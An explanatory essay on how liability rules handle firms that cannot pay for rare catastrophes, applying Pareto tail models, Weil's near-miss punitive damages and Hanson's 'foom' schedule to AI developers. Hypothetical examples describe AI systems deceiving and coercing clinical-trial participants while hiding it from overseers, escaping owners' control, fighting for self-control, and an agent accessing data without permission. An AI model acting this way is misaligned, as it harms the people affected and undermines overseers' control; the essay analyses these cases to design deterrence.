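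Borrowing does not always weaken the incentive for care. In one of Che and Spier's examples, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Care costs $18 and lowers the accident risk from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it charges no interest because it is certain to be repaid. The entrepreneur has $200 at stake, so care reduces the expected loss by $20, which is more than it costs.

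If the victims have first claim instead, the lender may lose its money in an accident, so it charges about 11% interest. The entrepreneur keeps only $167 after repaying the loan, and taking care saves $16.70, which is less than it costs. Making the lender pay any damages the entrepreneur cannot pay raises the interest further and leaves the entrepreneur with only $111 to lose in an accident.

Giving lenders first claim may lead the entrepreneur to borrow too much. An entrepreneur who also borrows against the $200 of future earnings, and spends the money at once, has nothing left to lose and takes no care. Che and Spier prove that, without regulation, a firm in their model borrows against its entire future cash flow and takes no precautions. Giving victims priority improves on this outcome, and it leads to efficient care if the firm could repay its necessary loan and still pay for the worst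 possible accident.

Che and Spier's preferred rule gives lenders first claim only up to a limit, such as the $300 needed for the medallion, and ranks any further debt behind the victims. The entrepreneur can then borrow cheaply but gains nothing from borrowing more to escape liability. A court would have to know how much the business needs to borrow, which is easier to determine for a taxi business than for a company developing a new technology.

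### Evidence that firms avoid liability

Ringleb and Wiggins produced the best-known estimate in 1990. Che and Spier report that the pair attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies moving risky work to small firms. Other explanations for such a broad change are hard to exclude. Che and Spier describe the later evidence as mixed. Brooks found in 2002 that oil companies had brought more of their operations in-house as liability increased. Ulph and Valentini found in 2004 that greater environmental liability led firms to take on more bank debt, though the effect was smaller when banks could also be liable.

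Individuals protect their assets too. Che and Spier cite a survey of people with more than $1m in personal assets, in which the share with an asset protection plan rose from 17% in 2000 to 35% in 2003.

These studies measure how people and companies arrange their assets and operations, not whether anyone became less careful. New York taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the rise was due to shielded assets and how much to changes in traffic or the number of journeys. The evidence that some firms try to escape liability is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much additional harm results.

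### Dividing a penalty within a firm

Accidents often involve several parties, such as a developer and the contractor that tests its system. Economists long held that how a penalty was divided between them did not matter, because they could undo the division by changing what they paid each other. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) shows that this holds only if the developer makes sure the contractor can always pay its share. If the regulator cannot see their private contract, the developer has no reason to do so, since the two pay less in total when the contractor defaults.

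For example, suppose a court imposes a $50m penalty but the contractor has only $5m. If the court charges the contractor 80% of the penalty, it collects $5m from the contractor and $10m from the developer, which is too little to make moderate care worthwhile. In Pommey's model, effort never rises, and generally falls, as the contractor's share of the penalty increases. A regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should charge the developer the whole penalty, and the developer can then reward the contractor for avoiding accidents.

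The answer changes when two partners both influence safety and either might be unable to pay. If the regulator charges mainly one of them, they can agree that the other will keep the profits after an accident. Pommey finds that, when the partners have equal costs of effort, the first partner's share of the penalty should be

1/2 + (E[l₁] − E[l₂])/(2D),

where E[l₁] and E[l₂] are the partners' average resources and D is the harm. If they average $10m and $20m and the harm is $50m, the poorer partner should owe 40% of the penalty.

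The regulator in Pommey's model aims only to reduce accidents and ignores the cost of prevention. This matters because a developer that faces the entire penalty may abandon a useful product. Pommey recommends a lower expected penalty in that case. He also finds that a contractor with most of the bargaining power may take more care than is efficient. If the penalty is more than the developer can pay, the regulator may collect more by charging the contractor as well.

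A related problem arises even in a wealthy company, because few employees could pay for a major accident they caused. The company can encourage them to be careful by paying more than they could earn elsewhere. *The optimal level of corporate liability* (1997) finds that the best level of damages depends on how the company's incentive to pay these higher wages compares with the benefit to society. The best level may therefore be higher or lower than the harm, even when the company can pay in full.

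## When rare disasters dominate expected harm

A payment ceiling has little effect if accidents rarely exceed it, and exceed it only slightly when they do. If harm is heavy-tailed, a few disasters far above the ceiling can make up much of the expected harm, and the firm pays for each one only up to the ceiling.

The usual model of such losses is the Pareto distribution. Every accident causes at least a minimum harm m, and the probability that it causes more than h is (m/h)^α, where α is the tail index. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times less likely, and if α is 1, they are only ten times less likely. Expected harm per accident is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, expected harm is infinite, because larger losses do not become rare quickly enough to offset their size.

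### How much of the expected harm a firm pays for

Suppose a firm owes damages equal to the harm but can pay at most t. Its average payment per accident is

m + ∫ (m/h)^α dh,

with the integral running from m to t. Dividing this by expected harm gives the share that the firm bears when α is above 1:

1 − (m/t)^(α−1)/α.

The table applies this to a large company that can pay $10bn and whose smallest accidents do $1m of harm.

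| Tail index α | Expected harm per accident | Firm's average payment | Share borne by the firm | Accidents above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3m | $2.98m | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.1 | $11m | $7.02m | 64% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1.05 | $21m | $8.38m | 40% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | $10.2m | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | Infinite | $98m | 0% | 1 in 250 |

At a tail index of 1.1, the company can pay in full for all but one accident in 25,000, yet it escapes liability for more than a third of the expected harm. Raising the most it can pay to $100bn would increase the share of expected harm it covers to only 71%. Covering 90% would take about $3,900 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year.

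### Preventing accidents and preventing disasters

Whether a court can correct this depends on what the firm's precautions do. Suppose α is 1.1 and care makes every size of accident less likely in the same proportion. Each accident avoided then saves society $11m on average but saves the firm only $7.02m. If the court multiplies damages by about 1.6, the firm's average payment rises to $11m and it has the right incentive. (The exact ratio of $11m to $7.02m is 1.57, but the multiplier has to be slightly higher because larger awards reach the ceiling more often.)

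The same multiplier does little to encourage precautions that affect only the tail. A safeguard that capped the harm from any accident at $1bn would reduce expected harm by $5.01m per accident, but it would save the firm only $1.03m, or $1.35m with the multiplier. A safeguard that capped harm at $10bn would save society $3.98m per accident and the firm nothing, whatever the multiplier, because the firm already pays only $10bn for any larger accident. If the firm made its whole distribution of harm less heavy-tailed, raising α from 1.05 to 1.1, society would save $10m per accident and the firm would save $1.36m.

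A firm in this position could build a good record of preventing ordinary accidents while neglecting the disasters that make up much of the expected harm. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found a similar pattern in nuclear power. They compared accidents that cost more than $20m before and after 1980, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The median cost fell from $283m to $77m, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. They note that tighter control of complex systems often suppresses small accidents at the expense of larger or more frequent extreme ones, and ask whether this happened in the nuclear industry. Their data can't show that it did, because more complete reporting of small accidents would also have lowered the median. The paper also does not study liability rules.

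### What efficient care means when expected harm is infinite

If E[h] is infinite, the total social cost x + p(x) × E[h] is infinite at every level of care that leaves any chance of an accident, so no such level minimises it. A 1% risk is still better than a 10% risk with the same distribution of harm, but the calculation can't show how much the improvement is worth, and taken literally it would justify any expense.

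Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the world's wealth is finite, which limits any monetary loss, but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better than the alternatives. They add that an analyst can always make the mean finite by imposing a maximum loss, but the results may then depend on the maximum chosen or even be misleading.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a similar impasse without assuming infinite monetary losses. He asked how much people today should give up to secure one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change may have damaged. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. In a standard model of risk aversion, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is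 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen by 99%.

The answer depends on the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures. If the growth rate, ln C, follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite. In practice people have to estimate the spread from limited observations. Allowing for this uncertainty gives ln C a heavier-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a fall declines only as a power of its size. The value of an extra unit, C^(−η), grows exponentially as ln C falls, faster than the probability declines, so the average is infinite.

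Weitzman then sets a floor on consumption, which he derives from the price society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that price is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" is that the value of an extra unit of future consumption rises without limit as this price rises, however many observations people have. A cost-benefit analysis of a possible global catastrophe may therefore depend mainly on the price of survival, which nobody knows. Weitzman limits the argument to risks that threaten society as a whole, so it would apply to an AI system that could destroy civilisation but not to one that damaged a single company's records.

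### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that the loss of welfare becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. He points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

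The theorem also requires a sufficiently heavy tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if η is less than one plus the tail index for falls in consumption. He estimated this index from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all declines above 15% and 2.4 for declines above 70%. Even with the lower estimate, the theorem would hold only if η exceeded 3.4, while Weitzman treats 2 as a plausible value. However, national declines are limited evidence about a global disaster, because a country whose economy collapses can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.

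Nordhaus's most useful point for liability is that an infinite expected loss does not always justify unlimited precaution. If asteroids could cause unlimited harm but no policy could stop the very worst ones, those asteroids should not affect policy. Likewise, a precaution that prevents only accidents below $10bn has a finite benefit, which a firm can compare with the precaution's cost even if total expected harm is infinite. Infinite expected harm remains a problem for precautions that make the worst accidents less likely, and a payment ceiling already discourages firms from taking those precautions.

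### Putting a limit on the worst loss

Nordhaus also argues that ice-core data put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the dismal theorem in its strong form. Weitzman's paper had anticipated this kind of reply. A limit on temperature does not limit the damage high temperatures might do, and any limit on damage only replaces infinite expected harm with a large finite value that depends on the limit.

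The limit's effect on care depends on how well care works. The table below assumes a tail index of 0.6, a minimum harm of $1m and a 10% accident risk without care. If care is highly effective, each extra $1m lowers the remaining risk by 63%, as in the earlier example with p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x). If care is less effective, the risk is 0.1/(1 + x), so spending $1m halves it and cutting it to 1% takes $9m.

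| Worst possible loss | Expected harm per accident | Efficient care if care is highly effective | Efficient care if it is less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10tn | $1.6bn | $5.1m | $11.6m |
| $100tn | $4.0bn | $6.0m | $18.9m |
| $1,000tn | $10.0bn | $6.9m | $30.5m |

Each tenfold increase in the worst loss raises expected harm about two and a half times. Efficient care changes much less if spending a little more on precautions removes most of the remaining risk. In that case, people who disagree about the worst case can still agree on roughly how careful a firm should be. If α were 1.5, the worst loss would hardly affect expected harm, which would be about $3m in every row.

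A firm with a $10bn ceiling falls far short of efficient care in any of these cases. If the worst loss is $100tn and care is highly effective, the firm spends $2.3m on care instead of the efficient $6.0m and leaves $40m of expected harm instead of $1m. To correct this, a court would have to multiply damages by about 680, charging $680m for an accident that did $1m of harm.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is less concerned about ceilings. He argues that heavy-tailed liability probably has little effect on safety spending, so a cap far above $200bn would reduce AI developers' activity without making them much more careful. He offers no estimate to support this. It would be true if developers ran out of useful precautions well before the cap affected them. But in the example above, a firm with a $200bn ceiling would spend $3.5m on care and leave $12m of expected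 harm, and removing the ceiling would still prevent most of that harm.

### Why the tail index is hard to estimate

Everything so far depends on the tail index, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Statisticians often estimate it with a method that Bruce Hill published in 1975. They take the k largest losses, divide each by the smallest of them, average the logarithms of these ratios, and divide one by that average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5% of losses and checking whether the estimate stays stable as k changes, but for some data it never stabilizes.

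If the tail follows a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard error of the estimate of α is about α/√k. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. The firm with a $10bn ceiling would bear 98% of expected harm if α were 1.4 and none if it were 0.8. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,900 large losses.

Averaging past losses is even less reliable. When α is 1.1 and the minimum harm is $1m, a record of 50 accidents has an even chance of containing no accident above $49m, although accidents above that size make up 68% of expected harm. A regulator with such a record would probably greatly underestimate the expected harm, and so would a careful and honest developer.

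More data from a model would not settle whether the mean harm is finite. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three models of the economic damage from carbon emissions 100,000 times each. Two produced thin tails. In the third, called FUND, the tail index fell below 1 when the model gave enough weight to the distant future. Under one set of assumptions, six methods of estimating FUND's tail index gave values from 0.6 to 1.8, so whether the mean appeared finite depended on the method. One of the thin-tailed models drew its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper limits, which largely explains its thin tail. Anyone who simulates AI disasters will face the same problem, because the assumptions about extreme inputs can determine the result.

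### Fitted values for nuclear, cyber and AI losses

Wheatley and colleagues estimate a tail index between 0.5 and 0.6 from 59 nuclear accidents since 1980 that each cost more than $20m. Earlier studies found values between 0.6 and 0.8. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for about 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents in Wheatley and colleagues' database, which goes back to 1946.

Even a Pareto distribution may misdescribe the largest accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds that a pure Pareto distribution would need an index of about 0.4 to explain Fukushima's share, and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are instead outliers, or "dragon kings", which come from a different process than smaller accidents. A runaway meltdown might be one such process. If so, a curve fitted to ordinary accidents would underestimate the chance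 of a disaster, however many ordinary accidents were on record.

Chen and Wang report studies that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and also found values below 1 across business sectors. Estimates for operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures, ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so, which shows that even a large dataset can seldom establish that the mean is infinite.

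AI has no comparable record of large losses. The known incidents, such as the Medicare breach, mostly did little measurable harm, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail of the loss distribution. Trout expects that data on past losses will be insufficient for pricing catastrophic AI risk, and that insurers will therefore have to model how disasters might happen, as nuclear insurers do.

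Cyber losses are probably the closest substitute, since many plausible AI accidents would spread through the same networks. But an index fitted to attacks by human criminals may not apply to AI agents that can copy themselves or coordinate in large numbers. AI also changes quickly. Some nuclear experts reject statistical estimates because engineers redesign reactors after each major accident, so past accidents happened at plants unlike today's. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in other industries that learn from their mistakes. That defence is harder to make for AI systems, which developers replace every few months.

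### When the developer and the public disagree about the risk

If the evidence cannot settle how heavy the tail is, reasonable people can disagree widely about it. A developer who believes α is 1.5 expects one accident in a million to do more than $10bn of harm. A critic who believes it is 1.1 expects one in 25,000 to do so, which is 40 times as many.

Under strict liability, the developer decides how much to spend on care based on its own belief about the risk. For the $50m accident with a probability of 0.1 × e^(−x), efficient care is $1.61m. If the developer believes the risk is only a quarter as high at every level of care, it spends $0.22m, even if it could pay any damages in full.

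Only some kinds of optimism have this effect. The developer's spending depends on how much it thinks care reduces the risk, which Franzoni distinguishes from how large it thinks the risk is. If, at every level of spending, the developer believed the risk was one percentage point lower than the public thinks, it would still spend $1.61m. A developer that overestimates how much its safeguards reduce the risk might spend more.

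Trout argues that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, a form of the winner's curse. Suppose ten firms could each release a product with an expected liability of $5m, and each estimates that liability independently. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $2m. The lowest of the ten will average about $1.9m. If the product is worth $3m to whichever firm releases it, there is an 82% chance that at least one firm will think it profitable.

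Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed companies. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion that developers misjudge them. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how wrong any particular developer's estimate is.

In Franzoni's analysis, the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on the level of care at which the injurer's and victims' beliefs about the probability of harm are compared. Negligence is better if the injurer thinks harm is more likely than the victims do at the level of care that strict liability would induce. Strict liability is better if the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victims do at the level of care that negligence would induce. When neither condition holds, a lawmaker has to compare the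 total costs of the two rules directly.

The right level of damages under strict liability depends on the same comparison, made at the level of care taken when damages equal the harm. Damages should exceed the harm if p_I is the lower of the two at that level of care, and be less than the harm if p_I is the higher. In the $50m example, Franzoni's formula gives damages of $200m. The developer then spends $1.61m on care, which is the amount the public would want.

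Franzoni treats both the victims' and the developer's beliefs as legitimate and looks for the rule that the two sides would agree on in advance. His reason for higher damages is that the victims, who think an accident is likely, value a promise of $200m highly, while the developer, who thinks one is unlikely, expects it to cost little. Some of the gain therefore resembles a bet, and Franzoni shows that all of it can be a bet if higher damages increase spending on care by too much. For anyone who thinks that competition has selected developers for their mistakes, correcting those mistakes is a more direct reason to raise damages.

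Either way, a court would need to know what the developer believes. Franzoni assumes that nobody can manipulate these beliefs, but if optimists owed more, a developer would have a reason to tell the court that it had been pessimistic. Internal forecasts written before the accident would be better evidence, though developers might slant them once they learned that courts read them.

Franzoni's case for negligence also assumes that a court can verify the injurer's care. If a developer is more worried than the public but its precautions are hidden, a court could still follow only his advice to keep strict liability and set damages below the harm.

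If the optimistic developer in the $50m example can pay only $50m, raising the award to $200m leaves its spending on care at $0.22m.

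## Charging more for accidents that could have been catastrophic

After a disaster, a court can't collect more than a firm has. But it may be able to charge the firm for the risk of that disaster earlier, while the firm can still pay. The obvious time is after a near miss, an event that caused limited or no harm but could plausibly have become a catastrophe.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of an accident that does $10m of harm and a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe that does $1tn. Expected harm is $10.1m, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. A developer that can pay at most $5bn expects to pay only about $0.15m in ordinary damages. If a court adds $1bn to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment rises to about $10.1m, roughly equal to the expected harm. This resembles multiplying damages to account for undetected harm, except that the developer pays extra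 for a loss that never occurred.

### Hanson's schedule

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a schedule of this kind in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system trying to improve itself makes a huge, secret breakthrough and rapidly becomes far more capable. Its values change without its owners noticing, and it eventually escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low.

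Hanson expects many near misses for every extreme case, because the scenario needs many things to go wrong together. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or seize control from its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. A developer that works hard to avoid these near misses would also make the worst case less likely.

He would hold developers strictly liable for certain harms caused by AI, require them to insure, and set damages at

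D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a number greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it had a wide scope of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
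- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Hanson leaves M and F open for debate. If M is $1m and F is 3, an accident that does $10m of harm leads to the following damages.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $11m |
| 2 | $99m |
| 4 | $891m |
| 6 | $8.0bn |
| 8 | about $72bn |

Each condition triples the damages, so a developer whose accident met four conditions would have paid $594m less if the accident had met only three. This gives developers a reason to build less dangerous systems. But a developer with $10bn would lose everything at either seven conditions or eight, so the damages give it no reason to avoid the eighth.

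Most of the conditions concern what the system was and how it behaved, which investigators may be able to establish from records. Negligent monitoring depends instead on the owner's care, which may be hidden.

The schedule also multiplies the harm itself, so with four conditions each extra dollar of harm costs the developer $81. An accident that did $100m of harm would cost $8.2bn, although it may have been no closer to a catastrophe than the $10m accident. The developer therefore has very strong, and equally strong, reasons to limit the harm and to understate it.

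The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent is a useful test case. The system acted as an agent, and if it ran on a general-purpose model, it also had a wide scope of tasks. Two more conditions are debatable. A court might or might not treat OpenAI's delay in recording the breach as negligent monitoring, and obtaining aggregated statistics without permission might or might not count as theft. To decide whether the agent deceived anyone, improved itself, changed its values or resisted its owners, a court would need evidence that OpenAI mostly holds. If the measurable harm was zero, two conditions would lead to damages of $9m and four would lead to $81m. (Without M, the damages would be zero however many conditions applied.)

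In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil explains that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would, because several of the conditions are matters of degree. He also finds the formula fairly arbitrary and sees no good reason to give every condition equal weight. The Medicare case supports the first criticism, since reasonable judges could reach figures that differ by a factor of nine.

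### Weil's formula

Weil proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability a developer would owe for a catastrophe into cases where a court can still collect. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10m. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1tn of harm on average, so the expected harm was $2bn. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20m in punitive damages, which is an equal share of the $2bn.

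Under Hanson's schedule, with M at $1m and F at 3, this developer would owe $99m instead of $2.01bn if the only conditions met were that the system acted as an agent and deceived people. Raising F to about 13.5 would bring the damages up to $2.01bn, but an accident that did the same harm and met four conditions would then cost about $370bn. Weil tries to measure the uncollectable risk directly, whereas Hanson's damages depend on how closely an accident resembles one particular scenario, so they would match that risk only by luck.

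Weil's formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

Here N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. It is unrelated to Hanson's count of conditions. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm for which a court could make the developer pay.

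EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harm.

To calculate N, a court has to decide how large a loss must be before it counts as uncollectable. Weil told AXRP he believes liability policies currently cover at most around $10bn, though his paper assumed a threshold of $1tn. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could insure for more. If the developer will pay up to its ceiling t after a disaster, N should include only the part of each loss above t. Otherwise the developer will pay for the part below t twice.

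Suppose a system has a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10tn of uncollectable harm, so that N is $80bn. Assume for now that it is also certain to cause a smaller accident that does $200m of harm. The system deceives some of the victims and harms others through ordinary errors that have little to do with the catastrophic risk.

| | Victims of deception | Victims of ordinary errors |
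|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $50m | $150m |
| Share of compensable harm, CP/CT | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Link to catastrophic risk, EP | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relative link, EP/EA | 3 | 1/3 |
| Punitive damages | $60bn | $20bn |

The two awards add up to N only because EA, the average link, is weighted by harm, which makes it 0.3. With a simple average of 0.5, the total would be $48bn.

### Accidents that might not happen

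A near miss is rarely certain to happen, so it matters whether CT means expected or actual harm. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he has also written that estimating it means finding out how much compensable harm the system has done. If the $200m accident had a 10% chance of happening, expected compensable harm was $20m and actual harm was $200m.

| | CT is expected harm ($20m) | CT is actual harm ($200m) |
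|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages if the accident happens | $800bn | $80bn |
| Expected punitive damages | $80bn | $8bn |

Using expected harm makes the developer's expected payment equal N, as it should, but a court would have to demand $800bn at once. Using actual harm produces a smaller bill but charges the developer for only a tenth of the risk. Weil's clinical trial example uses actual harm, because it divides $2bn among people who have already been hurt. The developer would have expected to pay less than $2bn unless it was certain to cause such an accident.

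A payment ceiling limits what either version can achieve. If an accident has probability q and does compensable harm C, and the developer can pay at most t, its expected punitive damages cannot exceed

q × (t − C).

With a 10% chance of a $200m accident and a ceiling of $10bn, the limit is $980m. That would cover roughly a 0.1% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, but only about 1% of the $80bn risk. By charging at the time of a near miss, a court can therefore collect for a moderate risk of catastrophe, but not for most of a very large one.

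### Which precautions the damages reward

Near-miss damages are meant to make catastrophes less likely, so it matters which precautions they encourage. Suppose the system in the clinical trial example had a 10% chance of causing the $10m accident, as well as its 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe. The developer could fix the fault that makes the system deceptive, which would halve both risks. It could train the system to avoid the particular misconduct that leads to lawsuits, which would halve only the risk of the small accident. Or it could keep the system away from critical infrastructure, which would halve only the risk of catastrophe.

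The table shows how much each precaution would save the developer in expected damages. The last column is for a developer that can pay at most $10bn.

| Precaution | Reduction in expected harm | Fixed $20bn charge for the accident | Weil's formula, actual CT | Weil's formula, expected CT | Weil's formula, expected CT, $10bn ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | $1bn | $1bn | $150m | $1bn | $500m |
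| Train away the visible misconduct | $0.5m | $1bn | $100m | $0.5m | $500m |
| Keep it from critical systems | $1bn | $0 | $100m | $1bn | $0 |

A fixed charge rewards the developer only for making the small accident less likely. It works if precautions against small accidents also prevent catastrophes in the same proportion. This correlation assumption holds for the precaution that corrects the fault but not for the other two. The fixed charge would lead the developer to spend up to $1bn on removing visible misconduct, even though doing so prevents only $0.5m of expected harm.

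Weil's formula with expected CT does not need the assumption. If the developer halves only the chance of the small accident, the punitive damages double, so the developer gains almost nothing. If it halves the catastrophic risk, N and the damages both fall by half. But with a $10bn ceiling, the developer loses $10bn after the accident in every row, so the formula has the same weakness as a fixed charge.

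The formula also gives these incentives only if the court knows how the developer's precautions changed the two risks. If the developer kept the system away from critical infrastructure and the court never learned of it, the court's estimate of N would stay at $2bn. Near-miss damages therefore reward hidden care less reliably than liability for actual harm does. But a developer that expects to face this formula has a reason to keep evidence that its system was safe, which would make some of its care less hidden.

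Weil told AXRP that courts should award more punitive damages for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP, the formula's measure of this link, affects only how the plaintiffs share N, although it seems designed to deal with weak correlation. If both links in the $80bn case were 0.01, the ratios would equal one and the developer would still pay $80bn in total. To reduce the total when small accidents are only weakly linked to catastrophes, a court would have to multiply by EP itself. That would stop developers from overspending on the wrong precautions, but they would then pay too little for the catastrophic risk.

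### Chen and Hua's model

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) analyses the correlation problem for products that can operate partly on their own, such as self-driving vehicles. The AI can cause ordinary failures that harm third parties, and it may also create an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that setting liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and make society better off, even if it also reduces research and development.

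An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A firm chooses how much autonomy to give a product. More autonomy increases the firm's earnings, the ordinary harm the product causes and the extreme risk.

| | Limited autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before liability | $12m | $20m |
| Expected ordinary harm | $2m | $6m |
| Expected extreme harm, which nobody can collect | $4m | $20m |
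| Net benefit to society | $6m | −$6m |
| Firm's profit if it pays for ordinary harm | $10m | $14m |
| Firm's profit if it pays triple for ordinary harm | $6m | $2m |

When the firm pays only for ordinary harm, it chooses high autonomy. Tripling the damages makes limited autonomy more profitable than high autonomy, because the high-autonomy product causes more ordinary accidents. That product also carries more extreme risk, so the higher damages reduce that risk as well. In this example, any multiplier above two and below six would change the firm's choice while keeping the limited product profitable.

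Research can be harder to encourage than limited autonomy. Suppose the firm has chosen limited autonomy and can spend $1m on research that halves both kinds of harm. This would prevent $3m of expected harm and, with triple damages, save the firm $3m, so the firm would pay for it. If the research halved only the extreme harm, it would prevent $2m of expected harm but save the firm nothing. No multiplier would make the firm pay for it, because the number of ordinary accidents would stay the same.

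Chen and Hua show more broadly that a well-designed liability rule can produce both efficient autonomy and efficient research when the research reduces the AI's risks generally. When firms can aim research at the extreme risk alone, liability cannot achieve full efficiency. The published version adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then do better.

The second result is directly relevant to advanced AI, because much of the research motivated by fear of catastrophe may do little to prevent everyday failures. An example would be a method for detecting whether a system is secretly planning to escape its owners' control. In principle, Weil's formula could reward such work by lowering N, but only if the court recognised how much the research had reduced the risk.

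### Removing the small accidents and leaving the large risk

Weil told AXRP he worries that companies facing near-miss damages might eliminate the accidents a court could compensate without solving the catastrophic risk. A developer that eliminated those accidents would pay nothing under any version of his formula, however large N was. In his paper, he sees no strong reason to expect the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents to leave the catastrophic risk untouched, but he allows that other policies might be needed if they did.

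The evidence on this point is thin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs that AI incidents are becoming less frequent for a given amount of use, while the largest loss from a single incident is growing. It contrasts an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit alleging that false claims by Google's AI search feature cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This pattern would appear if developers were removing small failures faster than large ones, but it would also appear if people were using AI for more important work. Two prominent cases are also weak evidence of any trend, and neither was much like a catastrophe.

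Near-miss penalties can be hundreds of times the harm done, which also gives firms more reason to conceal accidents. A firm with a $10bn ceiling and a 25% chance of detection will report an accident only if reporting costs it $2.5bn or less. The $20bn penalty in the clinical trial example is far above that, so a court would have to give up most of it to get such a firm to report the accident.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows how penalties can discourage a firm from looking for harm even before launch. In the model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers. Investigating more makes the public more likely to learn how harmful the product is, but makes the firm less likely to succeed in developing it. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm or ban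 the product if there is proof of harm, investigate within a budget, or try to ban the product without proof.

When the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm does not investigate. If expected harm is not very large, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, so proof of harm would only bring a fine. If expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The firm could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but the fine would then take all its profit. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a lawmaker who wants firms to investigate must accept some inefficient decisions by the regulator, for example by limiting fines when expected harm is large.

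Their model covers products that a firm cannot easily modify after learning they are dangerous, such as asbestos. AI developers can often retrain a system or restrict what it does, so they gain more from learning about its faults. Even so, a developer that expects a very large penalty for each near miss it discovers has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

### Catastrophes without warning

Near-miss damages also fail if a catastrophe happens without a near miss before it. With a $10bn ceiling on payments, a developer's expected payment is at most $1bn if the chance of a near miss is 10%, and at most $10m if the chance is 0.1%. Weil concedes that developers may rationally take too much catastrophic risk if they and their insurers are confident that small accidents won't occur.

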